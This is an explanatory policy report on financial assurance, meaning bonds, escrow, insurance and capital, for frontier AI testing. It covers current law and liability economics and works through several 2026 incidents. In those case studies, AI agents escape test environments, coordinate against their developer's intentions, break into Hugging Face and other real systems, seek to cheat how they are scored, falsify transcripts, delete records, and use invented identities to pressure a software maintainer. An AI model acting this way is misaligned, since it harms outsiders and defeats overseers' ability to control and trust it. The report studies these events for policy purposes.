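# Financial assurance for testing frontier AI systems before release

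## What financial assurance is, and how frontier AI is tested today

A company that wants to dig a surface mine usually has to post money before it starts. The mining regulator works out what it would cost to refill the pit and replant the land. The company provides that sum in cash or, more often, gets a surety to promise to pay it. A surety is a firm that guarantees other people's obligations for a fee. The regulator releases the money if the company restores the land. If the company goes bankrupt or abandons the site, the regulator uses the money to hire someone else to do the work.

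Financial assurance is the general name for arrangements like this one, which prove in advance that money will be available to meet a duty or pay for harm. One party, here the mine operator, posts the money or buys a third party's promise to pay it. The regulator holds it in this case, though a bank or an insurer can do so. The arrangement protects others, here the neighbors and taxpayers who would otherwise live with the pit or pay to fill it. An event called the trigger determines whether the money is paid out or returned. Bonds, escrowed cash, compulsory insurance and minimum capital are all forms of financial assurance, and they differ mostly in whose money is at stake and who can reach it.

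Financial assurance differs from a fine, which the government imposes after a violation, when the firm may have nothing left to pay with. The money from a fine also normally goes to the state rather than to the people hurt. The difference matters for AI because legislatures have so far chosen fines.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. Extending financial assurance to them would broadly mean that a developer posts a bond, funds an escrow account, holds extra capital or buys insurance before testing a powerful new model. The developer could lose money if the testing caused harm, or if it skipped tests it had a duty to run. This is meant to make developers take more care.

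Posted money can compensate victims only if somebody owes them compensation, and courts have two main rules for deciding that. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was, so the injured person has to prove only the harm and its cause. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than a reasonable firm would have and that lapse caused the harm, and the injured person has to prove both. The choice between these rules matters a lot for a fund meant to pay victims of an AI accident, because under negligence the parties could spend years arguing about what a reasonable AI developer does, in a field with few settled customs.

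### How developers and governments test a frontier model

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behavior before release. Testers examine whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, break into a computer network, or carry out AI research on its own, and they often switch off its safeguards to measure the most it can do. They also test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving help it should refuse, a practice known as red-teaming. Newer tests examine how the model behaves, for instance whether it deceives the people running it when it has a chance to.

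ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a fair picture of the usual range. It would have every developer cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- autonomy, which includes loss of control

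The group drew up the list with developers' current testing abilities in mind, but the tests are still immature. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of OpenAI's plan for federal law, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or a model's contribution to building its successors, and that even the hacking and weapons tests lack a common standard. Two competent testers can therefore disagree about whether the same model failed, which is a problem for any scheme that ties money to test results.

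Developers do most of the testing themselves, since they have the model first and know it best. They also give early access to outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, and to government institutes. The best known institutes are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers have partnered with both. The arrangement is still voluntary in the United States, where, as Khan notes, the White House's June 2026 executive order relies on developers to come forward.

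Developers run evaluations on partly trained versions of a model, again before staff start using it widely inside the company, again before release, and sometimes afterwards. The state laws described below address internal use as well as release. California's, for example, requires a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides either to release a model or to use it extensively in-house. But the laws' definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to evaluate it, so a developer can give an unreleased model to an outside tester before the duty to publish a report on it applies. A bond that took effect at deployment would not cover accidents during these earlier tests.

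The developer mostly decides what happens after a bad test result. Its published safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, is supposed to set thresholds and the response when a model crosses one. Typically the developer adds safeguards and tests again, limits who can use the model, or delays the release. No state law sets a score that a model must reach. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that no law in force or proposed at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

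The federal government has nonetheless stopped releases. In June 2026, by ARI's account, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI called this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme," and by August it said the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria." ARI campaigns for formal rules, so it has a reason to stress how informal the present ones are. Still, a developer in late 2026 faces a real chance that a worrying test result will delay its launch, and no published rule specifies when that would happen.

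OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power a tester should have. OpenAI's June plan would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with the framework Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails, somewhat as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

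### The law as of December 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to post a bond, fund an escrow account, carry liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital because it tests or releases a model. Lawmakers rely on disclosure requirements backed by fines.

| Law or bill | Status | Bond, insurance or capital | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
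| California, SB 53 | In force | None | Up to $1 million per violation (§ 22757.15) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None; developers pay the office's running costs (§ 1428) | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation (§ 1427) |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | None; developers pay administrative fees (section 18) | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation (section 25) |
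| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force | Insurance for notified bodies only (Article 31(9)) | For model providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | None in the section-by-section summary | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaching an emergency order |

Of the three state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and the New York State Senate (2026) text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat its definitions nearly word for word. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they use third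 parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may publish this summary on the day of release, after they have already decided to release the model.

Illinois goes further than the other two. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

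New York and Illinois collect money from developers in advance, but as a fee rather than financial assurance. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. Neither state holds the money to cover harm or returns it to developers with a clean record, and the Illinois charge is nonrefundable by default.

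The fines are small compared with the harms the laws describe. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), California can collect at most $1 million for a violation, which is a thousandth of that damage threshold and no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. Earlier versions had higher penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a predecessor bill with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures.

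Another weakness of these statutes is that a developer can rewrite the framework it is penalized for breaking, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. ARI alleges that each of the three leading developers has already walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. If a legislature added a bond to these statutes that was forfeited when a developer breached its framework, the developer would be choosing the conditions under which it could lose its money.

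The New York and Illinois laws both bar private lawsuits over violations and leave existing remedies unchanged, so anyone harmed by a model has to sue under ordinary liability rules. New York's law also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing financial assurance for AI testing. Article 60 governs testing of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, meaning trials on people or in workplaces before the product goes on sale. The market authority must approve the provider's test plan. The provider must generally obtain participants' informed consent and normally finish within six months. Paragraph 9 makes the provider liable under existing EU and national law for damage during the test, but does not require insurance or a deposit to back that liability.

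Article 31(9) requires notified bodies, the organizations that member states designate to check whether certain products meet EU rules, to carry appropriate liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability or does the checking itself. These bodies certify high-risk systems, such as some medical and biometric products, but not frontier models. Frontier models fall under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. The sanction for breaching Article 55 is a fine based on turnover, which the European Commission has been able to impose since August 2026. The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million.

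The federal measures are all still proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The most developed plan for frontier models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections and lists no requirement for a bond, insurance or capital. Instead, licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers on a continuing basis. Safeguards would have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. If a developer defied such an order, the maximum fines for a single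 violation would reach $1 billion after 100 days.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Compulsory insurance is not on that list, so a state might still be able to require it, though a court could well decide that an insurance mandate with safety conditions counts as verification.

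Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, relies on the government's power to block or reverse a deployment that fails testing. Khan's brief summary of it mentions no bond, insurance or capital requirement. On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that gives federal testing a role. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as principles for Congress. It is not bill text, so it has no clause that could require a developer to post financial assurance.

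Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that, on the day Cantwell's framework came out, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. OpenAI's plan would also keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, though Khan observes that it states this as a single principle and leaves the working standard to others. Both proposals concern what a developer might owe after an accident, while financial assurance addresses whether the developer could pay.

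## What the money would secure

A bond backs a particular duty, as a mine operator's bond backs the duty to restore the land. A "testing bond" for a frontier model could back three very different duties: paying for damage that a test does to outsiders (*test accidents*), running the promised tests in full and reporting the results truthfully (*honest testing*), and paying for harm after release from dangers that a proper test would have caught (*missed dangers*).

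The bond would compensate third parties harmed by a test accident, such as the owner of a server that the model breaks into or the people whose records are stored on it. The usual loss would be the cost of cleaning up, which would be far higher for a hospital than for a hobbyist. The bond would pay once an investigator traced the damage to the test, and its holder would return the remaining money after allowing time for hidden damage to surface.

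Of the duties the money could secure, honest testing is the most like restoring a mine. The developer owes work rather than compensation, and it can break that duty without hurting anyone. The money protects the regulator and everyone who relies on the test results.

The size of the assurance is hard to settle. A legislature could copy the mining rule and require the amount it would cost to hire someone else to do the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, gives a rough idea of that cost. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits, not counting salaries. But a developer could gain much more than that by skipping tests. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the state laws, takes in about $9.6 million a week, so launching a model a week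 early could plausibly be worth $5 million to it. If regulators caught one skipped test in four, the developer would have to face a loss of more than $20 million for skipping to lose money on average.

Money held against dangers that testing missed would protect users and the general public. The sum would have to match the harm, which could exceed the $1 billion that the state laws treat as catastrophic. Before the holder paid, someone would have to establish that the model caused the harm and that a proper test would have revealed the danger in time. The holder could return the money only when the model had gone out of use. That may never happen if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

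| Duty | Whom the money protects | Size of the sum | What triggers payment | When the money goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accidents | Outsiders whose systems, data or safety the test harms | Cost of cleanup and compensation, with no firm ceiling | Damage that an investigator traces to the test | After a search of the test records and a waiting period for claims |
| Honest testing | The regulator and everyone who relies on the results | More than the developer expects to gain by cutting corners | A skipped test, or a false or late report | Once a reviewer accepts the full report |
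| Missed dangers | Users and the public | As large as the harm | Harm after release, plus a finding that a proper test would have caught the danger | When the model goes out of use, if it ever does |

These duties can conflict. If a bond covers only test accidents, a developer can lower its financial risk by testing less, or by leaving the model's safeguards on during tests, which makes the tests less revealing. A legislature that required financial assurance against accidents would probably need to require it for honest testing too.

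American law has not settled who owes compensation after a test accident. The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law, but, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools with little human direction.)

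Accidents during testing should be the easy part of this dispute, because there is no customer to blame. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House, proposed protecting developers certified by a licensed private body from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but he would still hold a developer liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. He compares developers to power companies, which are not liable for a customer's misuse of electricity but can be liable for a fire that their own neglected lines start.

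### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with each other against OpenAI's intentions, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

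Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Others suffered smaller intrusions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and OpenAI (2026) had earlier listed four affected accounts on four other services.

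A bond for test accidents would have paid for this cleanup and for any losses Hugging Face's customers could show. Hugging Face's disclosure did not give a cost for the work. OpenAI could surely have afforded the cleanup, so the main benefit of a bond would have been faster payment, especially if its terms followed strict liability.

How long OpenAI took to disclose the attack on Hugging Face depends on which event you count from. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced this the next day. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and by July 16 Hugging Face had stopped them and disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents they were. In late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement, an OpenAI team had also seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet. In early July, the company cleaned up after an outage the agents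 had caused and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Under a bond with a 24-hour reporting rule, OpenAI would arguably have kept its money if the 24 hours began when it understood the attack, and lost it if they began at the first warning. A federal task force told developers in October to disclose incidents "immediately," which also leaves open when the duty to report begins.

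It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the duty of honest testing. The test produced poor evidence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The record of a test can therefore be false without any employee lying, and a bond that penalizes false reports would have to specify whether it covers such records.

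OpenAI did bring in outsiders within weeks, though largely on its own terms. It chose which dates METR could study and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any important removals. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. That concern is sensible for a group that works by invitation, but it would make METR an awkward judge of whether a developer should lose several million dollars. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely and open the most serious to independent researchers. A bond could make both practices a condition.

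### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the break-in on November 16. The state argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance (a hazard to the community at large). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

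The two sides give different accounts of who noticed the attack. OpenAI says its own security alert on July 19 led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference would matter a good deal under a bond that treated developers more leniently when they found their own accidents.

California's suit does not seek damages for Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of its repairs. The suit asks for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and remove the hazard, restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of related profits. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe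 $400,000 in total. A court could count far more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement to each user as one, and the surrendered profits could be far larger than the penalties.

The part of the state's case that best supports a bond concerns reporting. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and by Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If a court accepts these claims, OpenAI failed to report fully on dozens of occasions, most of which may have caused outsiders no loss. A bond covering accidents would have applied to almost none of them, while a bond securing honest testing could have been at risk each time.

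The mining model also fits badly here because a regulator can hire another company to refill a pit, but it can't realistically hire one to run OpenAI's research network. If OpenAI ignored an order to make its testing safer, the regulator could keep the posted money as a penalty but could not use it to pay someone else to do the work.

### Claude in real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the exercises connected to the internet.

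In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and noted that the same outside partner had built all four exercises. The harms were mixed:

- One model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
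- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it realized that the target was real.
- An early version of another model broke into third parties' systems when it was unable to abort its task.

Neither account gives a monetary figure. All four incidents were test accidents, and a bond would have paid for investigating the intrusions, replacing stolen credentials and restoring the deleted records. The victims would not have had to argue over which company had left the connection open, because they could have claimed on Anthropic's bond. Anthropic could then have recovered from Irregular whatever the two companies' contract allowed.

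Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on July 23. It found the first three incidents by the next day, notified the victims it could reach on July 27 and published on July 30. But the earliest of those three dated from April, and neither of the two organizations it had reached had noticed anything. The July report also didn't mention the deleted records, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August because its first search had missed some transcripts. A bond on the January test with a six-month window for claims would have expired before anyone knew there was a claim to make. A sensible bond would therefore stay in place until someone had searched the full records, rather than for a fixed time after the test.

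Anthropic found these accidents by choosing to look. If each discovery cost it money, the cheapest policy would be not to search, and victims who don't notice a break-in don't file claims. The bond terms would have to make concealing an accident much more expensive for the developer than reporting it. A fairly simple way to do this would be to pay accident claims out of one sum and take penalties for late reports out of another.

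### The UK institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its July test itself, on models that companies had developed. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused.

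AISI spotted the problem on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and contained it within about an hour. It disclosed the problem publicly on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, though AISI admitted that several cases came close to causing some. A bond for test accidents would have paid close to nothing, perhaps a little for the time that the maintainer and the code-hosting site GitHub spent on the cleanup. As for honest testing, AISI published the number of runs and actions and its own mistakes, including some faulty instructions that had led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope.

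It is harder to say who should have posted the money. The British government can pay for accidents at AISI, so a bond from AISI would add little. If Anthropic's bond covered tests by others, Anthropic would be paying for AISI's decision to allow internet access, and would have a reason to hand over fewer models or insist on gentler tests. It seems fairer to require the bond from whoever controls the test environment. That works for a government or a large developer, but a small evaluator might be unable to afford it, and good evaluators are scarce.

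### Harm that appears after release

None of these incidents triggered the duty to pay for missed dangers, because the harm came during the tests. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But the Mythos 5 case gives a good idea of how a claim would go. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, and it had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

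Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A customer harmed by similar recklessness after release would cite the 80% as proof that a proper test would have caught it. Anthropic could answer that nobody thought of the test until the accident, and both would have a point. The holder of the money would have to decide what a competent tester should have thought of at the time, which is the negligence question again.

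Ball's proposal would remove much of a developer's duty to pay for harm. A certified developer would owe nothing for harm that customers caused by misusing its model, so a bond for missed dangers would secure only the remaining harms. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that lied about its test results would risk losing it, which gives developers a reason to test honestly even if they have posted no money.

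## Why a developer that cannot pay takes too little care

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. If a developer owns $10 billion and its model does $100 billion of damage, the courts can take $10 billion, and they could take no more if the damage were $500 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay a judgment in full, and have argued since the 1980s that it will take too little care.

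Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model. A firm decides how much care to take, at a cost of x. More care makes an accident less likely, so the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. An accident does harm H. Society does best when the cost of care and the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its chance) add up to as little as possible:

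x + p(x) × H

Under strict liability, a firm that owns more than H pays for the whole accident. It faces the same total as society and chooses the same level of care. A firm whose assets, A, are smaller than H can lose only A. As Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes it, that firm minimizes

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Society would want the firm to keep adding care until another dollar of it prevented only a dollar of expected harm, which happens when −p′(x) × H = 1. The firm stops when −p′(x) × A = 1, and it gets there sooner because A is smaller. The less the firm owns, the earlier it stops, and in the 1986 version a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

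Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, five times its cost. But a firm with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million a year, and it would not buy it. A firm with $20 billion to lose would break even, and one with more would buy the precaution.

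The incentive is even weaker for precautions that limit the damage once an accident has started. If better monitoring would catch an escaped model early and cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, the $10 billion firm would go bankrupt either way, so the monitoring would save it nothing. Weil, a law professor, makes this point in *Your AI Breaks It?* about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

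A judgment-proof firm will also take on projects it should not. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the AI example, the $10 billion developer has an expected liability of only $100 million a year without the precaution, so it would go ahead with a model that earned it $300 million a year. The expected harm to others would be $1 billion a year. Even with the precaution, the expected harm and the cost of care would total $600 million a year, twice what the developer would earn from the model.

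Such a firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. A policy covering the whole $100 billion would cost at least $1 billion a year at a 1% annual risk, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that the firm could not have paid itself. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk buys no cover in this position, and that a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass some critical level. This is the main economic argument for compulsory insurance, since the firms least able to pay for the harm they cause are the least likely to buy cover.

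The argument applies mostly to harm to strangers. Shavell notes in the 2005 paper that when the victims are a firm's own customers, they consider the danger when deciding what to buy, and the firm can charge more for a safer product. The people whose data was on Hugging Face's servers had no such influence over OpenAI's testing.

### How negligence changes the result

Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care avoids all liability, whereas under strict liability, care only makes a payout less likely. If the courts treat the $100 million precaution as proper care, a developer that buys it avoids an expected loss of 1% of its assets each year, compared with 0.5% under strict liability. The precaution is then worth buying for a developer with more than $10 billion in assets at stake.

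| Assets the firm could lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy the $100 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Not under strict liability; breaks even under negligence |
| $15 billion | $75 million | $150 million | Only under negligence |
| $25 billion | $125 million | $250 million | Yes |
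| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Shavell proves the general result that firms need fewer assets to take the right amount of care under negligence than under strict liability, and that under negligence they will do so even with assets somewhat below the harm they could do. But negligence still gives firms too little reason to hold back from dangerous projects, because a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

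The result depends on care being effort rather than money. Money a firm spends on care is money it would have lost anyway in a ruinous accident, so care effectively costs less for a firm that might go bankrupt. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that when care costs money, the ranking can reverse, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. The effect is small when accidents are rare. In the example, the $10 billion firm would lose its $100 million anyway in only one year out of 200. This lowers the effective cost of care by half a percent and the break-even point under strict liability from $20 billion to $19.9 billion.

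A bigger problem is that the table assumes courts know which precaution to require. Weil argues that they usually ask only whether the developer skipped a well-established safety step that would have prevented the injury. If a developer does all the usual testing and a criminal then tricks its model into running a huge scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If Weil is right, negligence law gives developers a strong reason to follow standard practice but almost no reason to invent better precautions. Frontier testing needs new methods, as Anthropic's belated test of Mythos 5 showed.

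### What the owners lose besides the assets

The simple model counts only what a firm owns today, but the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If the $10 billion developer expects future profits worth $15 billion today, its owners would lose $25 billion in the accident, so the precaution is worth buying after all.

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled this fear in 2017 and found that it can make a firm take more care or less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarizes their result. A firm can fail because an accident ruins it or because it makes too little money. If an accident is the more likely cause, the firm may take even more care than a company rich enough to pay every claim. If the firm is more likely to run out of money, each dollar spent on care brings that closer, so it takes less care than even the judgment-proof model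 predicts.

AI startups have looked more like the second kind of firm. Trout cites a report that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and that the company's own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. A company losing that much has to worry about its next round of funding long before it worries about a court. The 2017 model may not fit such companies, though. It assumes that profits cluster around one typical outcome, but a firm making a major launch may either succeed or fail outright, as the paper acknowledges. In that case, care may rise and fall as a firm gets richer, instead of rising steadily.

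Some evidence from water pollution suggests that financial trouble makes firms careless. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that held pollution permits and later declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, their rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50%. Once in bankruptcy, they returned to the level of compliance they had well before the filing. Both models can explain the rise, but the simple one does not easily explain the recovery, because a firm in bankruptcy has no more assets to lose than it had a month earlier. A shortage of cash seems the better explanation, since bankruptcy lets a firm stop paying most old debts while it reorganizes, which leaves money for upkeep.

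### Moving the danger into a smaller firm

The firm also partly chooses A's value. A rich company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with little money, or pay a small contractor to do it, so that the business facing the lawsuit has almost no assets to lose. It can also pledge its data centers to lenders, who would then have a claim on them ahead of accident victims.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that American companies were splitting off hazardous work into small corporations to avoid liability. They focused on diseases that appear many years after a worker's exposure, because the delay gives a firm time to avoid the claims. Using data on small firms that entered the economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to large changes in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors.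 The evidence is indirect, since small firms enter an industry for many reasons, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits.

*Liability and organizational choice (2002)* found the opposite in the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska increased their liability. A contractor with no assets to lose takes poor care, and the company that hired it can end up paying some of the resulting cost. If that cost is high enough, the company does better to keep the work in-house. Contracting out therefore protects a company only if the courts don't hold it liable for harm the contractor causes.

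Frontier developers already use small outside firms for hazardous tests, presumably for their expertise. Irregular built the exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies. A developer could use the same arrangement to shift liability to a firm that couldn't pay. Courts can sometimes look past a subsidiary and make its owner pay, and Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the owner has money and can control what the subsidiary does. A testing bond would need a similar rule, because if a legislature set the amount according to the assets or revenue of whoever ran the test, developers could lower it by handing their tests to a shell company.

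### Can frontier developers pay?

Whether this applies to the leading AI companies depends on their assets and how much harm they could cause. In December 2025, Trout asked whether they could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. His figures date from around mid-2025. He works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

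| Developer | Position in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Probably not from cash, but perhaps by raising more |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; backed by Elon Musk | Likelier than the other startups |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; revenue running at about $2 billion a year | Only if investors put in more |
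| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue running at about $30 million and $100 million a year | No |

The startups' main assets were their staff, code and reputation, which are hard to sell to pay a debt. Employees can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. OpenAI's fate would have depended on whether its investors responded to the disaster by putting in more money or trying to get out.

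Trout concluded that inability to pay damages was not the main reason to expect developers to take too little care. He wrote that this "came as a surprise," since it contradicted his own earlier work and Weil's. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks other pressures matter more, especially the race between developers. He still favors compulsory insurance for catastrophes, because he thinks a specialized insurer could counter some of those pressures.

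Anthropic's public offering has since strengthened Trout's conclusion for the richest startups. The company went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, nearly 30 times the figure Trout used. If Anthropic itself received even a quarter of the money raised, that alone would cover a $20 billion judgment. Its shareholders have far more to lose than the $100 billion in the example, so the company has a strong financial reason to buy the $100 million precaution.

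Anthropic's market value overstates what accident victims could collect from the company. Much of that value reflects expected future profits, and an accident bad enough to produce enormous claims would probably also convince investors that those profits would not come. Shareholders would lose a great deal, which is what matters for deterrence, but victims could still go unpaid.

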